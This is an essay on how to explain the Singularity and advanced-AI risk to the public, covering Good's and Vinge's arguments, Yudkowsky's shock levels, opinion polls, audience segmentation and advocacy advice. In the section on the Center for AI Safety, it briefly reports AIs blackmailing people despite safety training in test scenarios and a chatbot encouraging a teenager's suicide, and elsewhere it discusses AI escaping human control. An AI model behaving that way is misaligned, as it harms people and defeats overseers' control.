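# How to talk to the public about advanced AI and the Singularity

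## What has to be explained, and what the public already thinks

Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have predicted that machines will become more intelligent than people and then change the world faster than people can foresee. They call this point the Singularity. Anyone who takes the prediction seriously eventually has to explain it to people who have never considered it, and who often find it frightening, unbelievable or both. Advice on how to do this goes back decades, and much of it conflicts. Some advocates fit the message to the listener, or begin with harms that people already feel, such as lost jobs. Others state the worst case outright. Others offer reassurance, and some critics want everyone to stop talking about apocalypse. To judge between these approaches, readers need to know what the claim is and what the public already thinks.

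### The argument from Good to Vinge

The core of the claim is an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and concluded that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

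Many retellings drop his condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Even so, he did not mean the argument as a warning. He opened the article by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

A loop of this kind does not necessarily grow without limit. In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on how many new fissions each fission sets off. Suppose that each improvement in a machine's intelligence makes possible *k* further improvements of about the same size. If *k* is 0.5, one improvement leads to half of another, then a quarter, and the total levels off at two. If *k* is 0.9, the total levels off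 at ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and intelligence keeps rising until it meets some physical barrier. Much of the expert dispute is about whether *k* exceeds 1, and whether it would stay there once the easy improvements run out.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) examined how such a loop would affect forecasting. Largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, whether through AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He argued that once such minds drive progress, it will speed up, and they will create still smarter minds at shorter and shorter intervals.

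Vinge conveyed the size of the jump by comparing it to the one from animals to humans. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each change has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran the same experiments at far higher speeds would be roughly as far ahead of humans as humans are of animals. Prediction fails at that point, because forecasters extrapolate from a past in which humans set the pace. Vinge thought science-fiction writers noticed this first, because their careful extrapolations kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

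He also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not think laws could prevent it, because anyone who held back would lose to someone who did not. But he took seriously the possibility that it would never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and hardware progress might level off before closing that gap.

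Researchers still work with Good's loop, but they now split it into several. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three feedback loops: AI improves AI software, AI improves chip technology, and AI expands chip production. Forethought expects the software loop to come first, because its only long delay is training new models, and the chip production loop to come last, because factories take so long to build. Even if better software alone cannot sustain an explosion, better software and better chips together might. The modern claim is therefore more conditional than Good's and harder to state in one sentence.

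### A word with several meanings

"Singularity" is an awkward word to use with strangers because people mean different things by it. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI sorted these meanings into three schools. In Accelerating Change, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, technological progress speeds itself up along curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. In Vinge's version, the Event Horizon, nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do. The Intelligence Explosion is Good's loop, in which intelligent machines design even smarter ones. The modest forms of these ideas support one another, but the strong forms conflict. For example, someone who extends the historical curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, makes a forecast that Vinge considered impossible and assumes slower progress than an intelligence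 explosion would produce.

Yudkowsky, with some irritation, added one more meaning, which he thought people made up after reading a blog post about a newspaper article. In this meaning, some crazy nerds expect an unspecified huge nerd thing to happen, and it is all "geek religion". A speaker who says "Singularity" to a general audience risks making people think of this meaning first.

Even the origin of the word is slightly unclear. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining it, but Vinge pointed back to the mathematician John von Neumann. A colleague remembered von Neumann speaking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge suspected that von Neumann was thinking of ordinary technical progress.

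Most people in the field now prefer other terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do about all the mental work a person can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every mental task, which is close to what Good meant by an ultraintelligent machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to popularize that term. Miles Brundage (2015), who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the earlier literature. Both terms probably appeal to people partly because they describe what a machine can do and leave open what happens to history afterwards. Some confusion remains, because people also disagree about when a system counts as AGI.

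Existential risk is a separate idea from the Singularity, although people often conflate the two. It means the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Vinge listed physical extinction as one possible outcome of the Singularity and doubted that it was the scariest, given how humans treat animals. A person can also expect an intelligence explosion without expecting a catastrophe, as Good did. Besides extinction, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers a takeover by whichever people control superintelligence, new kinds of weapons, and the question of what rights digital beings should have. A speaker with ten minutes has to choose which of these to discuss.

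### What people answer when pollsters ask

That choice is a matter of framing, which means deciding which aspects of a subject to put first, and it can change how people judge the subject. For example, shoppers tend to think better of minced beef labeled "80% lean" than of the same meat labeled "20% fat". Pollsters can't avoid framing either, so the wording of each question matters as much as the percentage reported.

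Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults in June 2026 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. More concerned was chosen by 52%, equally both by 37%, and more excited by 9%. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points.

Concern rose from 38% in December 2022, a couple of weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% the following summer, and has since stayed between 50% and 52%. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows larger shifts within age groups. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47% over the same years. Groups of this size have wider margins of error than the full sample, but shifts of 12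 or 13 points are hard to dismiss. The assumption that older audiences are nervous about the future while younger ones look forward to it no longer fits very well.

Pew's question is about daily life, and someone thinking of chatbots at school or automated phone lines could answer it without having heard of superintelligence. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked a question closer to the subject in late September 2026, the month a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning about extinction. Writing for the center, Caroline Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (the margin of error was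 2.9 points). Majorities in both parties said "too fast", with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans giving that answer.

In the same poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control (*64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, Associated Press in Fortune, 2026). Hardly anyone would tell a pollster that human control is unimportant, but respondents did not rate every goal as highly. Only about half gave the same weight to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The poll does not show what people picture when they hear "human control". Some may think of a rogue superintelligence, and others of a chatbot that will not put them through to a person.

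The party gap also depends on the question. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on human control, but YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were "very serious".

Attitudes to AI vary between countries, so American figures can't stand for the whole world. In 2026 the research company Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI made them nervous and, separately, whether they excited them, so a person could agree with both. Averaged across the countries, 50% were nervous and 51% excited. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) reports that in Britain 62% were nervous and only 29% excited, with excitement down eight points in a year. Ipsos places Britain in a cluster of anxious English-speaking countries that includes the United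 States. Only 35% of Britons felt that AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, against 54% across all the countries. British listeners can therefore be both nervous about AI and unimpressed by it, and a talk that addresses only the nervousness will be incomplete.

### Worry and salience

None of these questions measures salience, which is how high people rank an issue among the problems they care about. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and then not think about it again for a month.

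The difference shows up when pollsters make people choose between issues. Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and an issue can do badly on it simply because it does not come to mind. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) avoided this problem by including artificial intelligence in a list of issues, but only 1% of voters picked it as the biggest one facing the country, and another 3% placed it second. For the cost of living, those shares were 29% and 17%.

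Many more people name AI when they can choose several issues. In an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults in October 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy and 69% for health care. These results are compatible, since about a third of Americans now include AI among their important issues but almost none rank it first. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), on election day in November, about 4 in 10 voters named the economy as the top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy.

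AI may be rising in the ranking. Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, placed AI 29th of 39 issues in January 2026 but found that it had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other. Campaigners can cite the low rank to argue that the public still needs to be alerted to AI, or the rapid rise to argue that the public is becoming concerned on its own and mostly needs a reason to connect AI with the rent and the grocery bill.

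### The speaker's difficulty

So the speaker starts with a claim that sounds odd. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, a science journalist said he was astonished that smart people believe things he finds "preposterous", such as the resurrection of Jesus and Yudkowsky's expectations about machines. He had interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and by his own account it went badly. The claim has since come to sound somewhat less odd. In October 2026, Associated Press reporters in Fortune described machines escaping human control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern, with leaders of AI companies themselves calling for a slowdown.

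But a listener who no longer laughs at the idea may already be frightened. The same reporters spoke to Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He also brought up *The Terminator*, unprompted as far as the story shows, and said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. More detail about the danger might not help him.

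Speakers can't rely on an expert consensus either. Yudkowsky has argued for a sudden leap by a single project. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him publicly at length, expects a more gradual change across the whole economy, though one that also becomes very fast in the end. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has called an intelligence explosion very likely but predicted a slow start. Other experts doubt that any of this will happen. Presenting one of these views as settled misleads the audience, but going through them all gives people a good excuse to dismiss the subject. Yudkowsky's early answer, in 1999, was to ask how much strangeness a particular listener could take, and he drew up a scale of "shock levels" to measure it.

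## Adjusting the message to what a listener can take in

Yudkowsky took the word "shock" from the American journalist and futurist Alvin Toffler. Toffler's 1970 bestseller *Future Shock* describes what happens to people when their world changes faster than they can adjust. He modeled the term on culture shock, the disorientation of a traveler abroad. In a *New Scientist* interview quoted in Wikipedia's *Future Shock* article, he said that "you stay in one place but your own culture changes" so quickly that you might as well have moved to another country.

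Toffler introduced the term "future shock" in a 1965 article for *Horizon* magazine, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. He may not have invented it. Gioia notes in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* that Neil Postman and Charles Weingartner used it in a talk to educators in 1963. In the *Horizon* article, quoted in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), Toffler asked readers to imagine an entire society, including its weakest and most traditional members, suddenly transported into a new world. He expected mass disorientation. The symptoms he listed included anxiety, violence, depression and apathy.

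People still disagree about whether any of this happened. Gioia thinks the opposite did. A futurist who reassessed the book in APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) suspected that people have better "future shock absorbers" than Toffler expected, but could see the case for his view. The website io9 reported, in *"Futureshock" proves that the future really is unevenly distributed*, that some of the people it asked see future shock everywhere and others consider the idea obsolete.

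Toffler wrote about people living through rapid change, and Yudkowsky applied the idea to people who only hear about it, which is milder and much easier to escape. A listener who has heard too much can laugh, change the subject or decide the speaker is a crank.

### The scale from SL0 to SL4

Yudkowsky's first attempt at explaining the Singularity to newcomers made no allowance for differences between them. In a message to a mailing list of technological optimists, he asked for help with a form letter that would present fifteen ideas in a fixed order (Yudkowsky, 1996). It began with the steady doubling of computer power, because he thought that was the easiest argument to understand. It then raised the possibility of doomsday to hold the reader's attention, brought in uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) to calm the reader down, and closed with the claim that history is about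 to end. His sole goal was for the idea to "infect a majority of the human race ASAP", and he was rather impatient with people who wanted to discuss whether it was true.

By 1999 he thought the right message depended on the audience. His scale has five "future shock levels" (SLs), each defined by the technologies a person can consider calmly.

| Level | What the person can consider calmly | Who is typically at this level |
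|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Technology in everyday use | The average person, including most journalists and politicians |
| SL1 | The frontier of current technology, such as virtual reality, and living to a hundred | Programmers, scientists, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medicine that prevents death from old age, travel between planets, major genetic engineering | Science-fiction fans |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology that builds things molecule by molecule, AI equal to humans, uploading | Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits |
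| SL4 | The Singularity, superintelligence, the end of life as people know it | People who actively work toward the Singularity, and hardly anyone else |

The scale came with advice to go about one level beyond the listener's own. Someone who still finds virtual reality unsettling can hear about greatly extended lifespans, but not about nanotechnology or uploading. They might well believe a speaker who described those, and would then be frightened.

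Yudkowsky (2000) meant the scale to measure what no longer shocks a person, but many people misread it as a measure of knowledge or enthusiasm. In October 2000 someone on the same mailing list suggested that followers of New Age spirituality would score high, since they enjoy fanciful ideas. Yudkowsky replied that someone at SL2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at around SL −3, saying that pyramids still impress them. He conceded that almost everyone was using the levels to describe what fascinated them, and said he should probably revise the document to match.

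The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology and other future technologies, suggested that readers place themselves on the scale by looking for the highest level they could face with "calm acceptance". They had probably found it if the levels below seemed boring and the ones above seemed flaky. The institute added that careful wording can move people up the scale, and that someone could rewrite SL4 ideas to make them friendlier to newcomers. It also said that it did not endorse any level as the correct one. This caveat is important because readers may assume from the numbering that the people at the top are the ones who have understood.

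### Deciding how much to say

Yudkowsky applied the scale in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), a strategy document he wrote while seeking programmers and donors to help him build a self-improving AI by 2010 or earlier. He guessed that an article would have to reach at least a thousand readers to produce one useful supporter, and that an audience already at SL2 or SL3 would produce supporters at about ten times that rate. He would have been happy for everyone else not to hear about the Singularity at all. He now sees superintelligence as a deadly danger and wants as many people as possible to hear about it, so anyone who uses his early advice should remember that he wrote it to recruit supporters for building AI.

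The plan slightly relaxed the original rule, so that writers only had to avoid jumps of more than two levels. Vivid pictures of SL4 were suitable for SL2 audiences and above, and SL3 material was suitable for readers of *Wired*. But Yudkowsky thought writers couldn't say much about the Singularity without at least SL3 material, so he accepted that the general public might have to take a jump of three levels, despite the rule.

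He didn't want writers to remove all the strangeness, because he thought future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad. In *Memetics* (2000), his list of ten mock commandments for people spreading these ideas, he told them to use enough future shock for the audience to feel it, but not so much that the audience "runs screaming into the night".

His solution was to spread the strange ideas over several documents. A magazine article would contain only a few and would point to a website, which would contain more and link to the full technical case. Readers would choose how far to go. He also wanted the first document to be mild because a reader can follow a long, careful argument to a startling conclusion, but will repeat only the conclusion to friends. The first document should therefore still make sense, and not cause panic, when someone retells the highlights in the wrong order.

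Leaving things out can become lying, and Yudkowsky proposed a test for this, called "invariance under the whole story". A reader who later learns everything should not feel that the introduction was a lie. The risks, benefits and moral stakes must stay the same, although their scale may grow. For example, Yudkowsky believed that superintelligent machines would rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. An introduction could leave the details vague and still pass, because readers would imagine whatever they could cope with, but it would fail if it instead described a few mildly enhanced humans making scientific discoveries, because he did not believe in that future.

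This standard is stricter than that of most marketing, but still fairly lenient. The writer knows that many readers will picture something far too tame and doesn't correct them. Yudkowsky attributed this to the reader's bad visualization and did not consider it deception. Some readers would probably disagree when they found out, and a few would call it condescending.

Yudkowsky's readers used the levels to criticize one another's writing. One commenter on a short online introduction to existential risk judged its unexplained futuristic picture to be SL3 and recommended something closer to SL2, assuming that the readers were at about SL1. Someone replied that the article was surely for SL0 readers, who would need an SL1 picture. This drew the objection that SL0 readers think "hacker" means a type of criminal and have confused ideas of what AI is. The commenters also rated the risks, putting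 nuclear war at SL0 because most Americans understand it, asteroid strikes at SL2, nanotechnology at SL3 and runaway AI at SL4. They suspected that a short text could convey the importance of such risks to an SL0 reader, perhaps without naming any exotic technology, but would not change how the reader gave to charity.

The levels gave these people a convenient shorthand but no information about who the readers were. Nobody in the discussion seems to have asked a reader.

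George Dvorsky, a Canadian futurist and journalist, started from the same difficulty but reached a different conclusion. Most futurists write for a small audience that already likes radical ideas. According to the abstract of his talk, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies as *Covering the Future Beat* (2013), readers with no frame of reference for such ideas tend to dismiss them outright or condemn them. He offered advice on making the material accessible and relevant, but said writers should aim to present all the relevant information matter-of-factly, with analysis from experts, rather than to persuade.

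Dvorsky's rule of giving readers "all the relevant information" is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's mild first document. Readers who get everything relevant never discover later that the writer was holding something back. But somebody still has to decide what is relevant, and a news article has room for very little of it. Dvorsky also wrote as a journalist, whose job is done once readers are well informed, while a campaigner who wants a law passed needs more than that.

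### One claim and two listeners

Suppose a speaker wants to explain Good's loop, in which AI helps build better AI, to an office manager at SL0 and a science-fiction fan at SL2.

The office manager knows software and has probably used a chatbot. The speaker could say that AI programs can write software, and that building AI takes a great deal of software, so a company can use this year's AI to help make next year's. Each version might then arrive sooner than the one before, leaving less time to check whether it is safe. The speaker could compare this to a factory that keeps speeding up its production line without hiring more inspectors. This explanation stays within SL0 and SL1 and keeps the main point that the process could outpace the people in charge of it.

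With the science-fiction fan, the speaker can use a line that Yudkowsky recommended for a quick dose of future shock. If computing speed doubles every two years, what happens once AIs that run on those computers are doing the research? After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The times add up like this:

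2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

So within four years the number of doublings would have no limit. In reality something would prevent this, because the calculation assumes that research needs only thinking, when it also needs factories to make chips and time to run experiments. A science-fiction fan may well think of this objection, but an honest speaker should raise it either way.

Yudkowsky's test applies to both versions. If the speaker told the office manager that AI is just another software upgrade, the manager would rightly feel misled on learning later that the speaker expects machines far smarter than any human. If the speaker said only that nobody knows where the speeding up would end, the manager could hear the rest later without feeling tricked. The version for the science-fiction fan can also fail, because someone who enjoys the arithmetic may treat it all as entertainment and never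 connect it to a decision that a real company will make next year.

### What has moved since 1999

Some technologies have moved down the scale. Virtual reality headsets are now consumer goods and have dropped from SL1 to SL0. AI has moved much further. A machine that converses fluently on almost any subject would have belonged somewhere near SL3 in 1999, and schoolchildren now use one for homework. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. AI scored far lower when American voters had to pick the country's biggest issue, but the Public First question was about the next five years and let people name several concerns.

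However, many people now find AI believable but worrying, and they would still be in shock by Yudkowsky's definition. His scale treats disbelief and fear as signs of the same thing, which made more sense when only people who looked forward to superintelligence took it seriously.

The other SL3 technologies have hardly become more familiar. Uploading probably sounds about as odd to most people as it did in 1999, and machines that build things molecule by molecule have largely dropped out of public discussion. So the SL3 technologies no longer belong on the same level. Yudkowsky advised writers addressing SL1 or SL2 readers to mention both nanotechnology and AI. A speaker who did that today would be using nanotechnology, an unfamiliar idea, to explain AI, a familiar one.

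### Comfort and belief

*Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a blog post later republished for Yudkowsky's readers, objects to the whole idea of people moving up a scale. People's shock levels mostly rise as they learn more, which the author considered a sign of "human insanity". If you expect to raise an estimate next year, you already have reason to raise it now. A rational person's estimates should therefore be as likely to fall as to rise.

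The post blames the habit of imagining one future instead of many. It takes four possible technologies: molecular nanotechnology, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. A person who knows little about them might give each a 20% chance of arriving within a century. Someone better informed might give nanotechnology 70%, faster-than-light travel 8%, and the other two 1% each. Add up the chances, and both people expect the same number of new technologies on average:

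0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8
0.7 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.8

But if each has to describe the single most likely future, the uninformed person leaves out every technology they consider less than 50% likely and predicts no new technologies, while the better-informed person predicts nanotechnology. People then call the first SL0 and the second SL3, although the two expect equally radical futures on average and differ only about which technologies will arrive.

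Several commenters replied that this confuses comfort with belief. One described himself as a former Singularitarian who was happy to discuss any scenario, however wild, without expecting it to happen. Another compared shock levels to a fear of heights. If you stand at the edge of a cliff every day for a month, you can confidently predict that you will be less afraid at the end. That prediction is rational because it is about your emotions, not the cliff. A further objection was that higher levels seem "more correct" mainly to people who are already on them, and that people sometimes move down.

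Yudkowsky's clarification from 2000 supports the commenters, since he defined the levels by what people can take in stride. The post also exempts SL4, because that level concerns the consequences of one technology, superhuman intelligence, rather than the combined effects of many. But the post does identify a real mistake in how people use the scale. Repetition can make an idea feel normal whether or not it is true, so a speaker who has moved a listener from SL1 to SL3 has made the listener calmer but has not yet given them a reason to believe the ideas.

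### Groups instead of levels

A single scale also doesn't account for what the listener stands to lose. In 2024 the filmmaker Tyler Perry canceled an $800 million expansion of his studio after watching a demonstration of Sora, OpenAI's text-to-video program. *How to Conduct Future Shock* (Cannon, 2024) quotes him as saying, "It's shocking to me." Video software ranks low on the scale, but it shocked Perry because he understood what it could do to his industry.

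A listener's worldview also matters. Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, argues that his religion prepares people for rapid change because it already teaches that God's work is accelerating and that humans can become like God. Someone with those beliefs might find parts of SL4 familiar even with no interest in science fiction. Cannon's essay describes a small movement he belongs to, so it can't show how many other believers would react this way.

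Customs can shock people too, not just machines. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky pointed out that a film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and that people in the 16th century set cats on fire for entertainment. Customs change as much as technology does, and he expected even a good future to shock people in some way if they arrived without time to adapt.

Survey researchers can look for such differences without deciding in advance which one matters most. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) draws on a survey of more than 10,000 people, about 2,000 each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) explains how Seismic, a nonprofit that wants the public to take an interest in responsible AI, sorted the respondents into groups. For each of fifteen pairs of opposed statements about AI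 and the world in general, respondents placed themselves on a slider between the two.

Answers to such questions overlap. Someone who expects AI to damage the economy will often expect it to damage their own job prospects too, so counting both answers in full would count much the same opinion twice. The researchers therefore used principal component analysis, which turns the fifteen answers into combined scores that do not overlap. The first score captures as much of the variation between people as possible, and each later score captures as much as possible of what remains.

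The researchers treated each respondent as a point in space, with people who had similar scores close together, and modeled the points as a mixture of overlapping clumps of different sizes and shapes. A program started with rough positions for the clumps, calculated how likely each person was to belong to each clump, and then adjusted the clumps to fit better. It repeated the calculation and adjustment until the clumps settled. Adding clumps generally improves the fit, so the researchers used a formula that penalizes complexity, and ended up with 20 groups. They assigned each person to their most probable group.

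The first three scores together captured only 49% of the variation. If one scale could describe these people, the first score alone would capture most of it. Part of the remainder is surely noise, since nobody positions a slider precisely, and questions about such a wide range of subjects were likely to produce more than one dimension. The survey also did not measure shock levels. Even so, it would be hard to rank these respondents on a single scale without losing most of what distinguishes them.

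Two of the groups show what Yudkowsky's scale leaves out. Seismic calls one of them the Tech-Positive Urbanites and estimates that it includes 20.2 million people across the five countries. They are well educated, use AI a lot, and are more willing than average to trust it with their finances or with mentoring their children. They are also acutely worried about their jobs, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to say that AI could soon do almost everything they do at work. They would rank fairly high on Yudkowsky's scale, so a speaker who relied on it would expect them to be relaxed. In focus groups they talked about losing control, but they meant something closer to economic power than to a rogue machine. One participant from Illinois complained that rich people and "tech bros" only see dollar signs.

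The World Guardians, an estimated 31.2 million people, are older and more affluent, and prefer traditional television news. They worry less about their own jobs and more about future generations. Of them, 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in warfare, 54% are concerned about its role in politics, and 60% think there is too little regulation. A Guardian may be less comfortable with new technology than an Urbanite but more willing to discuss existential risk, because it fits with other dangers the Guardian already thinks about, such as climate change.

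Seismic singled out five of its 20 groups partly because their members were more likely to take civic action, so the portraits give little information about people who would never sign a petition. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that five fairly rich democracies are a small part of the world. Describing a group also doesn't show that a message written for it works better than a general one. To test that, researchers would have to give people matched and mismatched messages and compare the results. Neither Seismic's segmentation nor Yudkowsky's scale is based on such a test.

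In *The UK AI Compass*, which combines a survey of 2,911 British adults with five focus groups, Stone (2026) complains that people still discuss public opinion on AI in crude terms such as "excited or afraid". A speaker can't study a listener's attitudes as closely as a researcher can, but it takes only a minute to ask what the listener already uses AI for and what they are afraid it will change. The second answer may be more useful than knowing their shock level.

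## Beginning with what people already worry about

If the listener answers that they are afraid of losing their job, many campaigners would now advise the speaker not to change the subject to extinction, even if the speaker thinks extinction is the bigger problem. They believe that people who worry about something AI is already doing will listen to a larger worry afterwards, and that people who hear about extinction first will mostly stop listening.

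### Why campaigners start with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues make the fullest argument for this approach. They argue that when voters rank an issue low, lobbyists and officials largely decide what happens to it. They expected this to produce rules that suited the technology industry in the United States in 2025, so they wanted ordinary voters to care more about AI. They thought warnings of extinction had already had a fair chance, since prominent scientists had been issuing them for years and the press had covered them widely, but no mass movement had followed.

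As evidence, they looked at Google searches between August 2021 and September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, with a small peak in May 2023, when a nonprofit published a widely reported statement on the risk. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had talked at length with a chatbot. Search figures fluctuate with the news, as the researchers acknowledge, and someone who looks up a terrible story may do nothing further. Still, the reports of Raine's death led more people to look up regulation than years of warnings about human extinction had.

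Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this partly to two habits of mind. People remember information better when they can connect it to themselves (the self-reference effect), and they judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic). A parent can easily imagine a child growing too attached to a chatbot, but nobody has lived through a takeover by machines. The researchers admit that they have no direct experiments showing that these habits affect how people think about AI. They also recommend vivid stories of present harm "regardless of how common they may be", which is hard to reconcile with wanting the public to judge risks accurately.

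They drew their list of worries from Seismic's five-country survey, in which 60% of respondents were concerned about what AI would do to relationships and 57% about what it would do to jobs. Among parents, 69% worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI. Focus groups discussing jobs often talked about respect and being replaceable, as well as wages. The researchers concluded that most people see AI as part of whatever is making life more pressured and less stable, rather than as a separate problem. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) gives a similar picture of American voters, 79% of whom worried that the government had no plan for the displacement of entire industries.

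The people making this argument are campaigners. Seismic wrote the paper with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want to persuade everyone else to act too. This gives them an obvious interest in finding a message that works, though it is slightly to their credit that they decided against using the message that had persuaded them.

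### The Center for AI Safety's advice

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 statement, also gives advice on everyday conversation. The first of the six steps in its *How to discuss AI Risks* is to start with shared values. Everyone wants technology to work as intended, without cars that blow up or medicines that have unexpected side effects. A speaker can present worry about AI as the same concern with much higher stakes.

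The second step is to drop the jargon. The Center thinks two plain claims are enough: many experts expect AIs far smarter and more powerful than people to arrive soon, and there is a good chance that people won't be able to control them. It suggests replacing "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control", and "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes", so it isn't asking anyone to hide the worst case. Replacing "existential risk" with "human extinction" does lose some meaning, because extinction is only one kind of existential risk.

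Third, speakers should point to things that have happened. The Center's examples are deepfake frauds that fooled executives, AIs that blackmailed people despite safety training, and a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide. Speakers should describe these examples carefully, because the best-known cases of AI blackmail come from tests with invented scenarios. A speaker who presents one as an ordinary crime will lose credibility when the listener checks.

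The Center next advises speakers to talk about how they came to worry about AI, admit what they don't know, and avoid reciting a script, because people stop engaging when someone treats them as a "potential convert". It also advises them to listen first, though this step is fifth on its list, since the other person's concerns may lead naturally to the larger ones. For example, it suggests that someone worried about unemployment may really be worried about people losing control over their own lives. Someone worried about biased AI may be worried that AIs won't learn what people want them to learn, and someone worried about misinformation may distrust what AIs tell them.

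Finally, speakers should offer some hope. They can mention that governments have begun to test AI models and that citizens can write to their representatives. These examples go out of date quickly. The Center, for instance, still names the US AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed in 2025.

The Center for AI Safety offers no evidence that conversations go better this way. Most of the advice would improve almost any conversation, which is a point in its favor, but the links between small worries and large ones are specific to AI and need closer examination.

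### From a job to human control

Suppose that at a family dinner, a woman who keeps the accounts for a building firm says she expects software to replace her. Her cousin, who worries about superintelligence, asks what has changed at work. She says a program now prepares the invoices, and since last month it has also decided which late payers to chase. Her boss used to ask her about that. "I don't mind it doing the boring part," she says, "but nobody asks me anything anymore."

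Her cousin asks whether the boss could tell if the program made a bad decision. She says not really, and in a year nobody there will remember how to do the work by hand. He says this is close to what bothers him too. The companies behind these programs are trying to make them better than people at nearly everything, and if every firm and government office ends up like hers, he isn't sure how people would take the decisions back. She thinks this is a bit far-fetched, because someone can always switch the program off. He says her boss could switch theirs off tomorrow, and asks whether he would. She thinks about it and says he wouldn't do it during tax season.

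He then tells her that some experts think AI could escape human control and even kill everyone, that others think this is nonsense, and that he doesn't know who is right. He wants companies to be required to test their systems before selling them, and he has written to his representative about it. Then he asks whether her firm could at least keep one person who knows how to do the accounts.

The word "control" makes this conversation difficult because its meaning changes halfway through. The bookkeeper is losing control to her boss, who chose the software and can get rid of it. In the scenario her cousin fears, the boss loses control too. The bookkeeper's kind of loss can happen even when the software works perfectly, and many people who fear it have no interest in the cousin's scenario. Seismic's Tech-Positive Urbanites, for example, had something closer to the bookkeeper's situation in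 mind.

The question of whether the boss could still check the program and do without it connects the two worries. A firm that can do neither has a small version of the problem that worries the cousin. Without that question, an alert listener would notice that the move from "you may lose your job" to "humanity may lose control" is a play on words.

### Testing messages against each other

To find out which worries are most likely to move people, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly selected messages and picked the most and the least compelling as a reason to do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

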